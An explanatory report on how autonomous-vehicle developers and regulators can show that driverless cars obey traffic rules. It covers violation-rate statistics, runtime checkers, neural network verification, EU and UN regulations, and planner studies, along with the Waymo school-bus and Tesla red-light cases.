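Most developers cannot drive enough hours before launch to show that serious crashes are sufficiently rare. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To support that figure with driving records alone, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars driving 12 hours a day would need almost seven years, with no changes to their software.

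#### Repeated junctions and unfamiliar conditions

Encounters at the same junction aren't independent. Suppose all 3 million encounters come from 1,000 randomly chosen traffic lights, and the policy always runs certain lights, perhaps those partly hidden by trees. Passing the same lights more often adds nothing to what the test shows about other lights. If the test records no violations, it limits the share of lights that the policy always runs to about 3 in 1,000, a bound 3,000 times weaker than if all 3 million encounters were independent. If the policy always ran 0.2% of all lights, there would be a 14% chance that the sample contained none of them.

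The test conditions also have to match the conditions the car will drive in. Suppose a policy runs one in 1,000 red lights in snow and none in other weather. A summer test would find no violations. In a winter when 5% of red lights are encountered in snow, the car would run 5 in 100,000, 50 times the bound of one in a million.

#### What retraining does to the record

Developers retrain their policies often, and the formula does not count a previous version's record. Retraining may improve the car's behaviour at roadworks and slightly worsen it at red lights. A developer can rerun stored test scenes to catch known problems, but passing a scene that has influenced the policy's training is weaker evidence than passing a new one. The old record still has some value, since a lightly retrained network usually behaves much like its predecessor. But that similarity has not been quantified, and a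 developer would need to quantify it to use the old record in support of a claim of one in a million.

### What a proof about a checker leaves open

The induction described earlier shows that a car with a correct checker never runs out of safe options, however bad its policy is. The result depends on a list of assumptions. If $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are those assumptions, the probability of a violation in one encounter is at most

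$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(A_i \text{ fails})$$

For example, if the perception system mistakes a red light for green in one of 10,000 encounters, and the brakes deliver less than the assumed deceleration in one of 100,000, the car runs at most 11 in 100,000 red lights. The proof rules out the policy as a cause of failure, but the developer still has to measure the other causes. Showing that perception misreads fewer than one light in a million takes the same 3 million error-free encounters as before.

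This is still an advantage, because assumptions are often easier to test than a policy. Engineers can use recordings instead of a closed-loop test to check whether a program reads traffic lights correctly, because its accuracy depends very little on what the car does next. They can measure braking on a track. If the perception program is separate from the policy, its test results also remain valid after the policy is retrained. In an end-to-end network, perception and planning share weights, so retraining changes both, and earlier test results may no longer hold for a checker that takes its facts from the network.

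In the Bergamo experiments, testing exposed a failed assumption behind a correct proof. Bombarda and colleagues proved that their checker always orders "slow down" when the measured gap is too small, but one of their 800 checked runs ended in a crash with a vehicle that the program hadn't observed.

### How shared errors change the combined figure

A car with a checker breaks a rule only if the policy proposes a violation and the checker misses it. Suppose the policy proposes a violation in one of 1,000 encounters, and the checker misses 1% of violations regardless of their cause. The combined rate is

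$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that 20% of those violations come from a perception error that the checker shares. Both programs believe that the light is green, so the checker misses all of them. With $p$ for the rate of proposed violations, $s$ for the shared part and $m$ for the checker's miss rate on the rest, the combined rate is

$$p\,\big(s + (1-s)\,m\big) = 0.001 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01) \approx 0.0002$$

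The car now breaks the rule in about 2 of 10,000 encounters, some 20 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The following table gives violations per 100,000 encounters:

| Share of violations from a shared error | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

When the shared part is 20%, cutting the checker's miss rate to a tenth prevents almost no additional violations, while halving the shared errors nearly halves total violations. Even a shared part of 1% doubles the violation rate with the original checker, compared with having no shared errors.

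This share is also hard to measure. To test a checker, a developer can feed it 300 plans that run a red light. If it rejects all 300, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But the developer supplies the light's colour in this test, so it measures $m$ and contains no shared errors. Shared errors appear only among violations that the policy proposes by itself. If it proposes one in every 1,000 encounters, collecting 100 violations takes about 100,000 encounters. The car's own log doesn't reveal which of these are shared errors, because if both programs classified a red light as green, the log records a lawful crossing. Someone has to establish the true colour from another source, for instance by watching the video.

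Testing the whole car avoids the need to estimate $s$. Establishing a bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean encounters, again with an independent record of the true colour. A policy without a checker would need the same kind of statistical test, although the combined system should pass it much more easily.

### Can a proof about the network replace testing?

A developer might hope to prove that the policy itself obeys a rule. Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a condition for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so verification tools calculate with ranges of inputs instead of testing each one.

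Take a tiny network that receives $x$, the car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, with negative values for the left. It outputs the braking

$$y = \max(0,\ x) + \max(0,\ -x)$$

in m/s². The claim to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 for any $x$ between −1 and 1. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. This first calculation was too coarse because it ignored that the two terms can't both be large. The tool therefore splits the problem. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the sum is at most 1. The same holds on the other side, which proves the claim.

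Every unit of this kind in a network may need such a split, so 50 units can lead to $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, cases. Tools avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter ranges, and researchers compare the tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. The next year's competition still compared tools on scalability and speed, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition uses standard file formats for networks and for the properties to prove. These let a developer rerun a proof automatically after retraining, which is an advantage over collecting 3 million new encounters.

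The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained for unmarked intersections is small enough that this method could plausibly work on it. A developer could try to prove that the policy never chooses "drive at 5 m/s" when the car is just outside the intersection and a vehicle with priority is less than 30 metres away. Each of these conditions is a range for one of the policy's 18 input numbers. But this proof would cover only one decision. To cover a whole crossing, the tool would have to track the car's motion and the network's next decisions step by step, and the range of possible situations grows at every step.

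Policies that work from camera images have a different problem, which faster tools don't solve: nobody can define the set of all images that show a red light as ranges of pixel values. A developer can take one photograph of a red light and prove that slight changes to its pixels leave the policy's output lawful, but that proof doesn't extend to another junction or to the same junction in rain. The developer therefore needs many photographs and has to argue that they represent what the car will meet, which is again a statistical question. Verification can supplement testing for these policies but can't replace it.

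Even a complete proof for a policy that takes a list of objects as input would assume that the list is correct, so the policy would have the same kind of conditional guarantee as a checker.

### The argument for a checker, premise by premise

People who prefer a checker often say that it gives stronger assurance than training can. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The checker is simple enough to verify.
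2. Its inputs are reliable.
3. Its rules are the right ones.
4. Its fallback is safe.

If all four are true, the car complies whatever its policy proposes.

**Simplicity.** A speed-limit check only compares two numbers, so it is easy to inspect. For safe distances along the road, the proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* also covers the executable code. A checker for a whole traffic code needs a map, a prediction of what others will do and a program that finds fallbacks. Any of these can be wrong even if the formulas are proved correct. If some parts are learned, as in Waymo's validation layer, they are hard to verify for the same reasons as learned policies, and the evidence for them is also statistical.

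**Inputs.** A checker can allow for small measurement errors. If the car measures its speed to within 1 km/h, the checker can reject any plan above 49 km/h where the limit is 50. A margin like this doesn't help when the car misclassifies a red light as green or fails to detect a cyclist. The premise about inputs is the weakest of the four for most urban rules, because many of them depend on recognising something correctly.

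A proof that a car follows a rule can't establish that the rule's threshold is the right one. Maierhofer and colleagues treat it as endangerment if a driver with right of way has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. The European Commission's regulation sets different limits for crossing traffic, which apply where traffic law is not more specific. Traffic with right of way should not have to slow down at all, but on a busy road the regulation allows braking of up to 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A car approaching at 50 km/h would need about 53 metres to stop in this way. If the other driver has to brake at 2 m/s² on a busy road, a checker using the Commission's figures can accept the crossing and one using the researchers' threshold would reject it, even though both checkers could come with a flawless proof.

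**Fallback.** Stopping is safe in many places, but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. The regulation's emergency stop, called a minimal risk manoeuvre, should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and end in the safest possible place. Braking at that rate from 100 km/h takes 7 seconds and 96 metres, and the car must perceive its surroundings correctly throughout. Choosing the safest place also requires a fairly capable planner. Improving the fallback therefore makes it harder to argue that the checker is simple.

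The argument therefore works well for some rules and badly for others. For a speed limit, the law sets the threshold, the car measures its own speed accurately, and slowing down is nearly always safe, so the main doubt is whether the car has the right limit. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the checker has to estimate whether the person intends to cross, the threshold is open to dispute, and a needless stop may surprise the driver behind. A checker can still prevent many violations of such a rule, but the evidence for it is then measured violation rates, as it is for the policy.

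### What regulators and standards ask for

A European Commission regulation, in force since 2022, requires automated driving systems to comply with the traffic rules of the country where they operate. It covers vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The EU's small-series scheme limits registrations of vehicles approved through it to 1,500 per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit in March 2026, starting with automated valet parking, and added tests of whether the car gives way when it leaves a parking space and at junctions inside the car park.

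A separate checker is optional under the regulation. Manufacturers must explain to the approval authority which design measures keep the system safe, and the regulation lists a separate redundant system as one example. The others are falling back to part of the system, using different systems for the same function, and restricting or switching off automated driving. But the car must diagnose its own failures and stop if it can no longer drive. A policy that runs a red light because it misread the signal hasn't necessarily failed in this sense, since all its components may be working as designed. The regulation covers missed detections separately, under operational safety, and requires the manufacturer to show that they cause no unreasonable risk.

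The authority assesses the manufacturer's argument through spot checks, track tests and observation in real traffic, including compliance with traffic rules. Manufacturers have to show that the vehicle is no riskier than manually driven ones, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Assessing scenarios separately helps against the averaging problem described earlier, in which a policy ignores every level crossing and still meets its overall limit, but only if level crossings are among the scenarios assessed.

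Neither comparison measures whether a car obeys traffic rules, though. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the regulation takes human driving performance as its baseline, and that it is unclear how manufacturers should address anything beyond accident statistics. A car that rolled through stop signs as often as people do, and crashed no more often, could pass a risk comparison while breaking the requirement to obey traffic rules. The regulation sets no acceptable violation rate for that requirement, so manufacturers have no official number to put into the $3/n$ formula.

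#### The United Nations rules

Broader international rules are close to taking effect. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for identical requirements under two treaties, as AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty. Each member of that treaty must either bring the rules into its own law or explain in writing why it declines, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

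The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence, for an authority or assessor to review. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the system must comply with traffic laws. That standard is stricter than average driving, which matters because so many recorded drivers broke at least one rule. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools have to meet credibility criteria, so a manufacturer can't rely on 3 million simulated red lights without showing that the simulator meets those criteria.

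According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on the safety case, company processes and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the adopted text as technology-neutral. On these accounts, a manufacturer may argue from test statistics, a checker or both, as long as the argument convinces the reviewer. It is still unclear how much evidence a reviewer will need. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the drafters have been working on guidance to help authorities apply the rules consistently, with a version due in September 2026. Countries may also require more than the common text does. At a January meeting of the working party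 that prepared the rules, China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs.

#### Voluntary standards

Two standards describe how to build a safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument for the AI components. Neither prescribes a separate runtime checker, but a developer who uses one as a safety measure has to support the claims made for it, including any claim that its errors are independent of the policy's. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

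### Waymo's readiness criteria

Waymo combines several kinds of evidence and explains in *Safe to Deploy* that no single metric or method can evaluate safety on its own. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to decide whether its system is ready. Waymo applies them before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a software update that affects safety. This is a practical way to handle retraining, which reopens the question of whether the system is safe. Waymo can assess the new version without waiting for millions of clean encounters on the road. Data from driving after the release then show whether the system is as safe as predicted.

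For a claim about red lights, a case of this kind could include a proof that the checker rejects any plan to cross on red, a test of signal recognition on recordings, track measurements of braking, and closed-loop simulation of the whole system. Each piece tests an assumption that another one makes, but the case is only as strong as its weakest necessary part. If the recordings only show that the car misreads fewer than one light in 100,000, the proof and the braking tests can't lower that limit to one in a million. To claim a lower rate of running red lights, the developer would need evidence that something else, such as the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, stops the car when it misreads a light.

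A safety case also depends on who judges it. At Waymo, an internal steering committee and safety board oversee the decision. Waymo says it hopes to guide industry practice, since developers haven't agreed on how to demonstrate readiness. Its trouble with freeway construction zones, which led to California's order, suggests that even an elaborate internal process can miss or underestimate a problem. Waymo hasn't published the evidence behind its freeway decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a test was missing, a criterion was too lenient or the construction zones differed from those tested.

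## Does trained-in compliance hold in rare situations?

Whether a policy will obey the rules in situations that its tests didn't contain depends on what makes those situations rare:

- The place is new. A policy that learned to obey stop signs meets one at a junction it has never seen.
- The combination is new. The policy has learned to drive around parked lorries and to give way to oncoming traffic, but it has never had to do both while a pedestrian was crossing.
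- The rule is missing from training. For example, no recording showed a level-crossing signal, and no loss or reward covered one.

New places are the easiest to test, because a developer can leave some streets out of the training data. Combinations of rules are harder, because 29 rules form 406 possible pairs and 3,654 possible groups of three. Some can't occur together, but collecting examples of all the others is impractical. If a rule is missing from training, the policy will follow it only when the lawful behaviour happens to resemble something it has learned.

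### Thirty-four signs on unseen maps

Smirnova and colleagues compared trained and imposed compliance in the same simulated scenes. They started from the Russian traffic code and left out warning signs, signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and signs that don't occur in Moscow's sign database. Of the remaining 34, they dropped three that only end a restriction and merged three that have the same legal effect. That left 29 types of scenario: 11 about permitted routes, 8 about obstacles, 6 about priority and 4 about speed.

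For each of the 29 types, the researchers used 100 pieces of a real map of Moscow and made ten scenes from each piece, varying the starting lanes, speeds and traffic. They kept 20 of each type's 100 pieces out of training, which gives 29 × 20 × 10 = 5,800 test scenes. They timed the traffic so that the rule mattered. At a yield sign, for instance, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car approaches.

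This tests the planner in new places, but all 29 scenario types also appeared in training. Each scene was built around a single rule. Signs that are rare in Moscow had as many training scenes as common ones, so they weren't rare for the planner.

The researchers tested 17 planners. Eight were standard, and another eight were the same planners with imposed constraints. Near a sign, a program that encodes the rule restricts what the planner can do, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The network doesn't change, so this resembles a runtime checker. The last planner was a version of PlanT-2 fine-tuned on lawful drives. The researchers collected these drives by running the eight constrained planners in all 23,200 training scenes and keeping at most two successful drives per scene. The network learned to copy behaviour that written rules had produced.

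The standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in 2.9 to 9.0% of episodes. The fine-tuned planner did so in 72.3%, and the constrained planners in 64.3 to 80.0%. PlanT-2 appears in all three versions, which allows a closer comparison:

| Obeyed the sign and arrived | Original | Fine-tuned | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5.8% | 57.2% | 82.6% |
| Speed | 29.8% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
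| Obstacles | 0.7% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| Routes | 1.1% | 58.4% | 38.8% |
| All types | 5.9% | 72.3% | 67.3% |

Constraints handled priority better than training did, but training was better for obstacles and routes. A constraint can keep the car off a forbidden road, but the original planner still has to drive the detour, which it may do badly. The fine-tuned planner was trained on complete lawful drives along such detours. It also collided in 12.0% of episodes, compared with 28.5% for the constrained version.

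The comparison isn't quite even, because the training data included the best drives from all eight constrained planners. Constraints also helped some planners more than others. CaRL, which usually reached its destination but rarely obeyed the sign, went from the lowest joint score to the highest.

Judged only on whether the car obeyed the sign, the two approaches were about equal. The fine-tuned planner complied in 96.6% of episodes and the constrained planners in 94.3 to 98.4%. The fine-tuned planner broke the rule in 198 of the 5,800 episodes, and in another 1,430 it obeyed the sign but didn't arrive. More than a third of its violations came from two scenario types, crosswalks and roundabouts, where it complied about 81% of the time.

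However, each scenario type has only 20 test maps. Even a perfect record on them would leave as much doubt about other maps as ChauffeurNet's 20 successful stop-sign scenarios left about other junctions.

#### What happened without the signs' identity

To test whether the fine-tuned planner used the signs, Smirnova and colleagues repeated 580 of the test scenes with each sign replaced by an unlabelled object. The joint score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and sign compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The planner had therefore learned to respond to particular signs, unlike the Tartu policy, which drove almost the same way after the researchers hid its stop lines. Only crosswalk compliance stayed the same, at 100%, because the road markings and pedestrians were still visible.

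Compliance with visible signs was 90.3% in these 580 scenes, one variant from each test map, compared with 96.6% in the full test. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The paper doesn't explain it, so the full test's violation rate of 3.4% may be too low.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how a missing rule would affect the planner, since an unlabelled object has no meaning for it. The idea is only rough because the planner never saw unlabelled signs in training and may have reacted to their unfamiliarity. A proper test would leave one of the 29 scenario types out of training and then test the planner on it. The planner has separate input weights for each class of sign, and before training, the researchers copied the weights for new signs from the most similar class it already knew. Without further training, it would probably treat a new sign like the similar class at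 best.

Like the fine-tuned planner, the constrained planners received each sign as data. They also received the rule itself, so their results don't show how a checker would perform if it had to work out which rule applied.

Smirnova and colleagues also compared their signs with those of six other countries and found equivalents for between 84% of them (in France) and 100% (in Turkey). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the benchmark abroad, but the comparison covers only whether Russian rules exist elsewhere. It leaves out French rules with no Russian counterpart, which are the kind that would be missing from a policy's training.

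### Moving to another city

Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, tested a larger change of location by training a planner to imitate recorded driving in Boston and testing it in Singapore, then doing the reverse. The cities differ in road layout and traffic density, and people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. A second planner used no training data and ranked possible paths by seven written rules, with avoiding collisions as the highest priority.

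The method in the title combines the two. Both planners score the same set of paths, and the combined score of each path is

$$\beta = N_{\text{prior}}\,p + n$$

where $p$ is the path's share of the rule-based planner's preference, $N_{\text{prior}}$ is a fixed number of points for that planner to distribute, and $n$ is the number of points from the network. The network gives out many points in scenes that resemble its training data and few in scenes that don't.

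Suppose the written rules give 800 points to path A and 200 to path B. In a familiar scene, the network might add 1,000 to A and 9,000 to B, so B wins 9,200 to 1,800. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add only 10 to A and 90 to B, so A wins 810 to 290. The written rules therefore have more influence where the network has less experience.

These are the percentages of plans that led to a collision or left the road:

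| Planner | Singapore: collision | Singapore: off road | Boston: collision | Boston: off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in the same city | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Learned in the other city | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Written rules only | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.12 | 0.03 |
| Combined, learned in the other city | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

In Singapore, the learned planner trained in Boston left the road about three times as often as one trained locally. The rule-based planner rarely left the road in either city, but in Boston it had more collisions than the learned planner trained there, because it assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed. In one example, it planned to move off too slowly and a vehicle hit it from behind. Written rules therefore work in a new city only if the predictions they rely on are also accurate there.

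The combined planner depends on recognising unfamiliar scenes. For the planner trained in Boston, the network's points fell from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore. For the planner trained in Singapore, they fell by only a fifth in Boston, and the combined planner also improved less on the learned planner there.

These were open-loop tests of 3-second plans. The written rules included traffic lights and speed limits, but the scores counted only collisions and leaving the road, so the study doesn't measure whether the planner broke more traffic laws in the other city. More recent work, including the next study, tests planners in closed loop.

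In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found that their planner drove much worse in a town missing from its training data, even within the same simulator. The planner, which Smirnova and colleagues later fine-tuned, learned to imitate a rule-based driving program in CARLA from about 500,000 samples. On long test routes, its driving score was 28.6 when the training data included the test town and 13.4 when they didn't. The rule-based program scored 61.6.

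Without the test town in training, the planner still completed 83.4% of the route on average, down from 90.6%, so most of the lost score must come from collisions and other infractions. Unfamiliar streets may not be the only reason, because the training data was also less varied. Almost 40% of it had come from that town, and the researchers replaced that share by repeating samples from the other towns.

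### Shortcuts learned from correct driving

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested new combinations by changing single details of familiar scenes. Their planner takes a list of objects as input, so they could move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed.

One set of tests used roadworks. In the training data, roadworks always consisted of a warning sign with cones behind it in the car's own lane. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones and left the sign, it didn't react to the obstacle. The planner had learned a fixed response to cones, which worked in training because cones always marked a blockage in the car's own lane.

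Another shortcut affected whether the car gave way to oncoming traffic. To pass an obstacle, the car has to enter the oncoming lane, and the program it imitated pulled out only when that lane was clear. In the training data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore always had a clear road ahead. The researchers turned the stationary car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed when the car reached an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming lane was still occupied.

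The Surrey researchers attributed the icy-road failures to demonstrations that broke the rule, but here every demonstration was correct. Selecting lawful drives can't remove this kind of shortcut, because the perfect correlation in those drives creates it. The data would need examples in which the car has already begun to turn and then has to wait. Training the planner on slightly shifted and rotated positions weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. Smirnova and colleagues rotated the car by 5 degrees in their fine-tuning, less than the angle at which the speed jumped, so their version may still have the shortcut.

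Traffic law generally requires a driver to stop after a collision, but the same planner's training data contained only successful drives, so it had no examples of this rule. In many cases, the planner kept accelerating after hitting something and often caused further impacts.

Despite these failures, the planner did well on a standard benchmark of 150-metre test routes, scoring 92.4 compared with 97.0 for the program it had imitated. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect similar shortcuts in camera-based policies trained on the same data. They also point out that CARLA's obstacles and timings vary very little, so some of the failures may be specific to it. Recordings of real roads vary much more, though they too contain very few crashes.

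### Waymo and the school buses

All US states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children on a two-lane road without a median. State laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians, according to Education Week (2026), so the same manoeuvre can be legal in one state and illegal in another.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It noted that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

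Atlanta's schools counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving while children board and leave buses. Topka, a regulator, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

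#### The stated cause

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had also designed its system not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the system, while yielding, could determine that it was in the bus's way, and that it then "reasoned that it should proceed".

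On this account, the cars generally recognised the school bus and began to yield. Making room for the bus is also sensible when it is about to move, but this conflicted with yielding when the bus was stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the situation wasn't rare on the road, but tests that examine each behaviour separately can miss a conflict between the two.

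The explanation may not cover every case. According to the same article, the affected software was first released on 20 August 2025, but Atlanta's count goes back to May.

#### After the software update

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the company's safety chief said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received a 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car slowed for a crossing adult and child but didn't stop. By then, Waymo and the school district had collected data on different light patterns, which suggests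 that recognising the bus's signals may have been part of the problem.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. A preliminary report by accident investigators at the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

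In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations the regulator identified happened after the update was complete. The regulator has not concluded that the update failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. Most violations could have come after the update even if they did not become more frequent, because the period after it was longer and the number of encounters may have grown.

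Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If its cars met 2,000 school buses a week over 20 school weeks, a clean record in those 40,000 encounters would put the violation rate below about 1 in 13,000, at 95% confidence. But a citation requires a camera or a witness. If only a quarter of violations would have led to a citation, the bound would be about 1 in 3,300.

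The comparison with human drivers is similarly incomplete because it omits how many school buses each group encountered. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's figure of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, compared with about two dozen by its own cars at that point. Human drivers also meet far more school buses, so these totals don't show whose violation rate is lower.

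#### What the records show about training and checking

The public records don't show whether a learned model, the validation layer or hand-written code made the cars drive on. The complete system, including any checks Waymo ran on the road at the time, allowed a plan that broke the law. If the validation layer had a rule about school buses, the rule contained a mistake, received wrong information or was outweighed by another consideration. If it had no such rule, it had no basis for rejecting the plan. The case is therefore evidence that using both approaches doesn't guarantee compliance, but it doesn't show which approach is better.

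### Tesla and red lights

Red lights are among the most common situations in city driving, so the recordings used to train a policy should contain plenty of examples. Yet in October 2025 the US regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, partly because of reports that cars had run red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a news report from that month, gives the total as 58 reports, including some of cars changing lanes against the direction of traffic. Fourteen involved crashes, with 23 people injured.

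In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system failed to identify traffic lights correctly or didn't stop completely. The regulator also planned to examine how the cars behave at level crossings, which are much rarer. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if the regulator finds an unreasonable safety risk. Waymo's school-bus case has already gone through a preliminary evaluation and a recall, but it isn't yet clear whether the remedy worked.

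The 58 reports show that violations of a common rule occur, but they don't give a violation rate. If 100,000 of the cars each met ten red lights a day with the system on, they would meet 365 million a year. One violation per million would then mean 365 violations a year, most of which would cause no crash and might never be reported to the regulator. The person in the driver's seat is also supposed to step in, which may prevent many violations the system would otherwise commit.

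Even a large set of examples doesn't cover every situation in which a rule applies. A policy trained on millions of red lights may never have seen one behind a tree or at an oddly angled junction. The public figures don't separate failures in such cases from failures at ordinary junctions. As with Waymo, they also don't show whether the fault lay in a network's training or in another part of the software.

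### Rare situations and the runtime checker

A runtime checker uses written rules and doesn't learn from examples, so its rules are the same in rare situations as in common ones. It can apply them whenever its inputs describe the situation, but not otherwise.

A red-light formula works the same in a new place, provided the car correctly identifies which light governs its lane and what colour it is. Checkers have their clearest advantage when rules apply in new combinations. A developer with 29 rules needs 29 formulas, not another 406 for the pairs, because a plan has to pass every formula that applies. But if two rules conflict, such as one that requires the car to stay behind a school bus and another that requires it to get out of the way, every plan fails unless someone has foreseen the conflict and decided which rule comes first.

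If nobody has written a formula for a rule, the checker accepts plans that break it. The developer can add a formula without retraining the policy, which is faster than collecting hundreds of lawful drives. But the car must already detect the facts the formula uses. For a school-bus rule, those are whether a vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing, whether the road has a median and which state's law applies. Similarly, a checker whose inputs cover only signs and lights can't account for a police officer's hand signal.

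Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner repeatedly hit fences on some country roads while making room for oncoming vehicles, because its list of objects didn't include fences. A checker that used the same list would have accepted those paths, even with a carefully written rule against collisions. A learned policy that works from camera images at least has the fence in its input, though it may not have learned to avoid it.

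The constrained planners in TrafficSignBench also had the correct rule for every scene, yet they broke it in 1.6 to 5.7% of episodes. The paper doesn't analyse these violations. One possible reason is that the constraints act only near the sign, so a car that arrives too fast may be unable to comply in time.

#### When the input is unknown

A checker can be more useful in unfamiliar situations if its inputs can take the value "unknown". Suppose a car can't read the signals on 50 stopped school buses, and 40 of them have their lights flashing. If the checker treats an unreadable signal as off, the car may illegally pass those 40 buses. If it treats the signal as on, the car stops for all 50, and only 10 stops are needless.

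The rarer the danger, the more needless stops a cautious car makes for each violation it prevents. If only one unreadable signal in 1,000 were flashing, the car would make 999 needless stops to prevent one violation. It also needs a way to set off again, because the signal may stay unreadable. The Waymo that stopped lawfully in Austin on 12 January committed a violation when it set off again, because the person it consulted gave the wrong answer.

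## Rules with exceptions, conflicts and instructions from people

A van has broken down on a two-way street with a solid centre line, and a driverless car stops behind it. The van fills the lane, so the car can only get past by crossing the line.

Suppose a strict runtime checker enforces the rule "never cross a solid line". It rejects every path around the van, so the car can only wait. Waiting is a safe fallback and obeys the rule, but the car makes no progress for as long as the van is there.

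A policy trained by imitation does roughly what the recorded drivers did in similar scenes. If they pulled out around a broken-down van once the oncoming lane was clear, it will probably propose the same. But from behind, a broken-down van looks much like one waiting in a queue at a red light. A policy that can't tell them apart may overtake the queue on the wrong side of the road.

A developer can also rank the rules, putting the safety of oncoming traffic first, getting past a blockage second and not crossing a solid line last. The car then waits for a gap in oncoming traffic and crosses the line.

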